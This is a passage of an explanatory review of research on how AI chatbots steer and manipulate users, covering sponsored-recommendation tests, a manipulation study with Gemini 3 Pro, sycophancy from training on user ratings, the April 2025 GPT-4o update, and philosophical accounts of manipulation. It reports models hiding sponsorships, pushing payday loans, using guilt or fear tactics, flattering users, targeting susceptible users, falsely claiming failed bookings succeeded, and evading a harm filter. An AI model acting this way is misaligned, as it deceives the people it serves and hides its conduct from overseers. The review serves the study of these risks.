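In the e-book experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade. A company might give a milder instruction and let the model decide when to follow it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models in that situation. The users were simulated, so the study measures what models recommend, not what people buy.

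In the main test, the model worked for a flight-booking company and could recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The system prompt suggested giving priority to sponsored airlines but did not require it. Details in the user's message, such as an occupation, hinted at a high or low income.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 per cent of the time.

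On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of users who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of those who seemed poor. This may reflect how much the extra cost would matter to each. To test this, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the company's commission, varied both, and fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

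The log-odds rise with the probability of the recommendation. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the user's loss, and γ is how much it responds to the company's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $250 more, the fraction after β is −0.25 for a user with $1,000 and −0.00125 for a user with $200,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the sponsored flight less often to the poorer user.

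Most models had a positive β, which suggests that they take some account of what a bad recommendation costs the user. Their response to the commission was less consistent. The positive β is only partly reassuring, because the cheaper flight is the better buy for the wealthy user too, and models often recommended the expensive one. Even when a user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the expensive one in about 21 per cent of trials.

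Poorer users sometimes fared worse. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline, and the researchers recorded whether the model still suggested a sponsored alternative. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick did this for 53 per cent of poorer users and 31 per cent of richer ones. Qwen 3 Next showed a similar gap, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the alternative more often to richer users.

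When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and the price in 21 per cent. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. As with the e-books, the problem was mostly selection and omission.

#### The payday-loan test

The most serious conflict involved payday loans, which are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap people in debt. A simulated user in severe financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote a well-known payday lender when "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave the model a good reason not to mention the lender.

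Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lender in 0 to 1 per cent of trials. Every other model in this test recommended it in at least 60 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so every time when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus's result shows that a model can take the sponsor's instruction into account and still decline to recommend something harmful.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated several of these tests on twelve models, ten of them with openly available weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each recommended the payday lender in all 100 trials, and the ten open models together did so in 958 of 1,000. In the flight test, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option less often than Wu and colleagues had found. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. Exact rates for a particular chatbot may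 therefore go out of date quickly, even if the broader pattern holds.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its success in changing people's minds, since a model may use such tactics without persuading anyone, or persuade people with ordinary arguments. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

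Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Slanted cards:** participants read a fixed set of cards that favoured one side, without talking to a model.
- **Hidden goal:** participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a secret instruction to argue for one side. The instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent information.
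- **Told to manipulate:** the model had the same kind of goal, plus instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a civic group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a bonus on their chosen investment strategy. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't know this until the end.

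The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model favoured.

| Subject and outcome | Slanted cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
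| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The cards partly fill the gap left by the e-book experiment by showing what one-sided text can do without a conversation. On finance and policy, talking to the model changed many more views than reading the cards did. On health, the model with a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the model less engaging, and the health cards, which imitated reviews from other users, may have been unusually persuasive.

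Actions changed less than opinions did. Chatting made people more likely to sign a petition, but the differences in donations and in payments for supplements were not statistically significant. In finance, people were more willing to stake their bonus after talking to the model, but they staked it on whatever strategy they had chosen, so part of that increase could come from feeling more confident after discussing the decision.

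#### Counting the tactics

Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt other sources of information. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of responses from the model given only a hidden goal, even though its instructions had not asked for any of these tactics. If each response in a five-response conversation had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, about 84 per cent of participants talking to the first model and 37 per cent of those talking to the second would have met at least one.

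When the model was told to manipulate people, it used the tactics more than three times as often. On policy, 49 per cent of people switched sides, compared with 46 per cent when the model had only a hidden goal, but the difference was not significant. The extra instruction did make people more likely to switch sides on health, and in finance it increased the share who moved further towards an option they already favoured. The number of tactics is therefore a poor guide to their effect, but this does not mean that they never work.

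Individual tactics showed no simple pattern either. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources. The first result could mean that these appeals backfire, or that the model used them when someone was already resisting.

The counts are approximate. The language model that searched for tactics agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult cases. When another language model played the participant, the rates of manipulative responses roughly doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how often a model would behave this way with real people.

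Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened a view they already held. A company that tested its model only on Americans could misjudge the model's effects elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments could have changed people's views too. The difference between the cards and the chatbot is evidence of steering but does not show how much of it was manipulation.

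### What a choice worth a dollar can show

After choosing an e-book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Across the five versions of the shop, between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people pushed into a choice they didn't want should have readily taken the money.

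A less flattering explanation is that readers had little at stake. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so a reader who followed the chatbot's advice usually swapped one suitable book for another and had little to regret. In every version of the experiment, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. The experiment shows that a chatbot can determine which book people pick when they don't much mind which one they get, but it does not test whether a chatbot can get people to spend $7.40 on a book or to buy a bad one.

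Some participants minded when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. When they were allowed to reconsider, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points in chat with placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points in search. Labels made no difference to these declines, although the people who saw them had known about the promotion from the start.

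The effects could be smaller for real purchases. Someone buying a laptop can read reviews, ask a friend, compare prices and send it back. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look books up elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window. The stakes in the second study were also low, with bonuses of a few dollars, partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

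Other differences could make the effects larger. A real advertiser would promote products that suit the customer instead of picking them at random. The e-book task took about eleven minutes, but people may come to trust an assistant they have relied on for months. The advertiser could also lose influence if people discovered the promotion and stopped believing the assistant's other advice. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test either possibility.

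Effects reported in journals can also shrink in practice, as those of nudges did, mainly because of selective publication. That is less of a worry for the e-book study, because Salvi and colleagues registered their plans in advance and reported predictions that failed. But the effect could still be smaller in a different setting.

The e-book result probably applies best to cheap products that are hard to tell apart, such as phone cases or paperbacks, where shoppers have little reason to check. It is much weaker evidence about mortgages. The payday-loan test doesn't add to that evidence, because it shows only that models will recommend a harmful loan, not that a person in debt would take one. A company with a shopping chatbot could learn more by randomly varying whether the chatbot promotes sponsored products, then comparing what customers buy and return, and whether they come back.

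## How do chatbots steer people without being told to?

In the experiments with e-books, flights and public policy, someone had told the chatbot what to promote. A chatbot can also push people in a consistent direction without being told to, because developers train it partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how chatbots are usually trained. A model first learns from a very large body of text. The developer then collects people's judgements of its answers and often trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict them. Further training uses these predictions as the reward, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Newer methods add other material, such as examples generated from a written specification of how the model should behave, but human feedback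 still plays a central part.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he walked out of a family dinner after an argument with his brother, and asks whether he was right. The chatbot could take his side or ask how his brother saw the evening. If people in his position approve of the first answer more often, training will make the chatbot take the user's side more often. The man may then put off calling his brother, as he was half planning to do, even though nobody at the company was trying to influence that decision. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

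Training a chatbot on ratings from its users creates an incentive to influence them, much as training a feed to maximise clicks does. Different studies cover different parts of how training on approval affects behaviour, but none traces the whole process from a change in training to a change in what users do.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from its users' ratings. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. The training repeated four steps:

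1. The model talks to many simulated users.
2. Each user's reaction produces a rating, and the best and worst conversations count as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
3. Training makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the others less likely.
4. The new version of the model talks to users again.

The researchers built situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating. In one, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of a chatbot that encouraged it. In another, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans. When bookings failed, it learned to claim that they had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Larger models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful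 behaviour.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users in the therapy-style conversations to 2 per cent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Some invented approval rates show why training would favour this.

| How the model behaves | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Overall approval |
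|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply, but targeting raises them by 1.2 points. A company that tracked only the average rating would see a slightly more popular chatbot.

The model could tell the groups apart because the text introducing each user contained hints about their character, such as being gullible or relying too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the text did not describe susceptible users as gullible, so other differences were enough. A real chatbot might find such cues in its memory of earlier conversations.

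Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The trained models' sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed, and they matched the original model's scores when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The researchers also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

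These results depend on how the simulated users gave their ratings, and the researchers admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward bad answers, if such people exist, but it does not show how common they are. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period as some evidence from real people. In that study, training on human approval led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions.

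### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than six months after Williams and colleagues released their results, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

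The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation is that the thumbs data and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to resign tomorrow without another job. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs signal, the rewards are

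frank: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

The frank answer scores higher when *w* = 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering one scores higher when *w* = 0.5 (0.75 to 0.65). The ranking changes when *w* passes one third, even though the answers are the same and the main signal still favours the frank one. Several small changes could each look harmless when tested separately but together push the total past such a point. OpenAI says the individual changes had looked beneficial on their own.

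The checks before launch had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval can't reveal that a model has become too good at winning it. The company's other tests also looked good, though none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions.

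In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is unusually direct evidence about a deployed system. However, OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the account does not describe retraining the model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see how much they mattered. OpenAI also suspects that the chatbot's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases. The account does not mention the chatbot targeting susceptible users.

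#### Does a preference model have the same bias?

A chatbot may learn to steer people even if its developer doesn't reward raw approval. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 conversations in which a chatbot might take over the user's judgement, for example by telling someone what to do about a personal dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each conversation. The researchers checked whether the answers the preference model scored highest were more likely to take over the user's judgement than answers picked at random.

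They were neither much more nor much less likely to do so. That is better than a reward that favours such answers, but a model that already gives them would have little reason to stop. The researchers used artificial conversations and selected those most likely to bring out the behaviour, so the test shows which way this preference model pushes, not how often real users receive such answers.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

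OpenAI's account does not cover how the update affected people's behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how sycophancy affected people who had fallen out with someone.

On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of cases. The average across 11 models was about 48 percentage points higher. Most answers took no clear position and were left out of these rates. For a typical model, only 885 of about 3,000 answers counted.

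The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's verdict on every one of these posts was that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to give a bare verdict on these posts and could not answer that both people were a bit unreasonable. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, seems to be an average of differences in percentage points. An ordinary ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose only posts where the human verdict went against the poster, which makes the human rate of affirmation zero.

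Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Participants in all three then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour.

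| Difference between the sycophantic and the critical version | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about the situation than the chatbot did and had already formed a view. Half a point is still a noticeable change after one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

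The main difficulty is that the live experiment had no neutral chatbot to compare with the sycophantic one. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The half-point difference could therefore come from flattery making people less willing to apologise, criticism making them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble creating a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

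Greater willingness to apologise may not always have been the right result, either. The real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The problem with the sycophantic chatbot is that it would have supported them whether or not they were at fault.

The effect may occur because sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to their point of view. The man who left the family dinner would hear a lot about his own feelings and little about his brother's. Making the answers warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that a human had written the answer did not either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

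#### Trust and return use

People who got sycophantic answers also rated the answers' quality 9 to 15 per cent higher across the three experiments. In the live experiment, they rated the chatbot about 8 per cent higher on competence and reliability and 9 per cent higher on integrity, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to bring it similar questions again. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, at about the same rate as other participants described the critical one that way.

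This helps explain how the GPT-4o update passed its trial. If people give higher ratings to answers that leave them less willing to make up with someone, a company that trains on those ratings will get more such answers. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intention to return only by a rating that people gave just after the conversation. They did not check whether anyone came back or rang the person they had quarrelled with.

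### What 1.5 million conversations show

Experiments like these assign people to a sycophantic chatbot, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Software classified and summarised the conversations so the researchers did not have to read them.

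The study looks for "situational disempowerment". A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment when she does not really hold that view, which would distort her value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that fails to express her position. Submitting it would distort her action, even though her beliefs and values are intact.

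Disempowerment is different from behavioural steering. A chatbot that helps a shy person send a message she has long wanted to send changes her behaviour without disempowering her. Losing a skill is not disempowering either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values.

Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below for moderate and severe potential come from a summary by Anthropic, and the last column gives the paper's rates for conversations with signs of actual distortion.

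| What the chatbot might distort | Example of severe potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user hands it all moral judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands it decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

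The rates vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The classifier's errors limit how reliable these figures are. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still confuse "moderate" with "severe" quite often. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the cases behind the 1-in-1,300 figure would be mistakes. Some cases were also missed, because the filter that removed irrelevant conversations discarded about a tenth of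 the relevant ones. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

#### People who ask to be told

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing sycophantically. In some severe cases, users said they were being followed or had a divine mission, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". It rarely made things up outright. When it risked distorting value judgements, it typically judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". When it risked distorting actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives, sometimes with instructions about when to send them.

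Users mostly asked for this guidance. They wanted to know whether they were wrong or what to say next, and they seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that they were not "being passively manipulated" but were voluntarily giving up their judgement, and that Claude went along with it. For the same reason, it thinks reducing sycophancy will not be enough, since a chatbot can write a frank and sensible message for a man to send his wife and still be making the decision for him.

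That conclusion comes from the company that makes the chatbot, and an answer may not have respected someone's judgement even if they asked for it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential distortion was more common when people showed signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment or dependence, or treated Claude as an authority. These correlations don't show whether dependence leads to distortion or whether people whose judgement is already poor come to depend on the chatbot.

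#### Ratings and the trend

Claude's users can also rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, values and actions. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in the laboratory.

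The share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and then returning to say "it wasn't me". This is partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these conversations. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs continued to give high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A developer who waited for complaints before correcting the model would therefore miss these cases.

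The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the rise came from more talk about personal subjects, though the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started giving ratings. If better models make fewer plain errors, users will also report fewer, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample even if they have not changed. Anthropic says sycophancy itself has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

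#### What happens after the conversation

Each transcript covers a single conversation, so it may not show that a user who sent a message Claude drafted regretted it a week later. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. They found no cases involving values, but may have missed some, since people rarely announce that they have adopted someone else's priorities. Other errors could make the figures too high, because a user who types "sent it" may not have sent anything.

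A transcript has no comparison group. A woman who leaves her partner after Claude calls him abusive might have left anyway, or might have stayed and been worse off. To find out whether the chatbot changed her decision, researchers would need to follow similar people who got different answers, or no answer. Anthropic suggests interviews, studies across several conversations and randomised trials as next steps.

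### Suggestions while writing

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words while the writer is still working out what to say, whereas a chatbot that drafts a whole message gives the user something to read before sending it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that tended to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

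Jakesch and colleagues chose the assistant's slant, so their experiment shows what a slanted assistant can do, not whether ordinary ones are slanted. But an assistant could acquire a slant from its training data without anyone choosing it, and the writer would see the same suggestions. Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found similar shifts in opinion on other social issues, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shifts. In both cases the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the results don't show how long the shifts last.

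Assistants can also make different people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, were more similar to one another than essays written without help. Essays written with the original GPT-3, a related model, were not. This fits the idea that training on approval narrows what a model suggests, though two models are too few to establish it.

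The loss may not be equal for everyone. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had Indian and American participants write about cultural subjects with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. The idea that people who write alike will come to think alike is still a hypothesis. Testing it would mean following writers for months and asking them about subjects on which the assistant had never made a suggestion.

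## Where does steering end and manipulation begin?

If a chatbot assures a man he was right to walk out of a family dinner, and this puts him off ringing his brother, the chatbot has steered him. It is harder to say whether it has also manipulated him, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They agree more readily that it is neither rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, nor coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Most writers place it somewhere between the two, but other kinds of influence lie there as well. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview is neither reasoning with the interviewers nor coercing them, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that this doesn't look like manipulation either.

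How a company defines manipulation affects which practices it changes. A company that thinks manipulation has to be hidden will label its advertisements. One that thinks of manipulation as pressure will stop its companion app from making people feel guilty, but may leave its advertisements unlabelled.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, almost nothing would count as manipulation. Nearly everyone would call it manipulation if a subliminal message made people buy a Coke without thinking about it. But subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and people still do plenty of thinking when they are manipulated in everyday life. For example, a woman whose friend makes her feel guilty about missing a party still considers whether to go.

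A looser definition of manipulation counts every influence that isn't rational, which is too broad. A graphic picture of a diseased lung isn't obviously manipulative, even though it may tell a smoker nothing new. Nor is it obviously manipulative for a parent to ask a child how she would feel if someone took *her* toy, even though the question appeals to feeling as much as to fact.

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, takes the middle position that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that many harmless influences are not meant to engage reflection. For example, a passenger who shouts "Look out!" gives the driver no time to reflect. Sunstein could reply that no reflection is needed in an emergency, but his definition would then need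 a separate account of how much reflection each situation calls for.

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it. They deliberately interfere with that ability, so that people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. This covers the guilty friend, who is reasoning, but badly. One problem, raised in the encyclopedia, is that there are many kinds of reason. A feed that keeps a student up until two works against her reasons to sleep. But if she would sincerely rather be tired than miss the videos, it is unclear whether her health or her preference should determine what she has reason to do.

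### Influence that people do not notice

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They add that it is intentional and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account is attractive mainly because it separates manipulation cleanly from persuasion and coercion, since people who argue or threaten do so openly. It also explains how manipulation damages autonomy, because people can't question or resist an influence they don't know about.

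Klenk argues that much manipulation happens openly. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows who is targeting her and why, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. His tactic is not hidden, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

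He also objects more generally that if manipulation is hidden by definition, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride is no longer manipulating her once she sees through him. Whether he manipulates her then depends on how alert she is, and governments might prefer educating victims to stopping salesmen. This objection seems weaker than the examples, because "deceive" works the same way. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one, but is still to blame for trying.

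Anyone who accepts the hidden-influence account has to decide what must stay hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* lists several candidates, including the intended result, the psychological mechanism and how the influence was produced. If hiding the last of these is enough, any undeclared AI-written text that influences someone is manipulation.

In the e-book experiment, most readers still picked a sponsored book after a warning and a "Sponsored" label. Whether the chatbot was still manipulating them depends on what manipulation has to hide. If it only has to hide the promotion, the label ended the manipulation but hardly changed what people did. If it has to hide how the chatbot persuades people, the manipulation may have continued, because readers may not have connected the label with the way the chatbot played down the alternatives.

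### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision. On this account, deception is only one form of manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello both a false belief about his wife and an unjustified rage. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but grants that it avoids the counterexamples to defining manipulation as hidden influence.

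The concept of trickery is useful for analysing AI systems because it includes influence that doesn't rely on false statements. For example, a shopping chatbot may mention that a rival book opens slowly but leave out that the sponsored book does too. Everything it says may be true, but it still makes the reader pay too much attention to a minor fault.

The account must specify whose standards apply. If the standards are the manipulator's own, the father in Barnhill's example is not manipulating his daughter, because he thinks it appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty. If the standards are objective, people who sincerely pass on their own mistakes may count as manipulators. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

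Nagging and emotional blackmail are harder to explain on this account. A man who stays at home because his flatmate would otherwise sulk for a week hasn't been tricked, since his belief about the flatmate is accurate and his wish to avoid the sulking is reasonable.

Such cases suggest that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The account fits nagging and guilt trips well, but not pure misdirection, where the victim feels free throughout. Most writers who discuss the account therefore claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure. Even that claim needs a limit, because a shop whose sale really does end on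 Friday pressures its customers without manipulating them.

Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, arguing that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His account is close to the provisional definition of direct manipulation, and it covers more cases than trickery or pressure alone. An objection in the encyclopedia is that joining two accounts with "or" doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. This is a gap in the theory, but it matters less in practice, because a company testing a chatbot can look for deception and exploited weaknesses without knowing what unites them.

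### Not caring whether people see their reasons

Klenk offers a single explanation that is meant to cover all these cases. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, and defines it by two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

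A manipulator in this sense picks a method because it works, and would have picked it even if it showed the person no reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares this manipulator to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

The definition fits systems that companies tune by trial and error. In an A/B test, a company keeps whichever message gets more people to subscribe, without measuring whether the message helped anyone see why they should. Even a chatbot that gives accurate reasons would count as manipulative under this definition if its operator chose those reasons only because they sold best.

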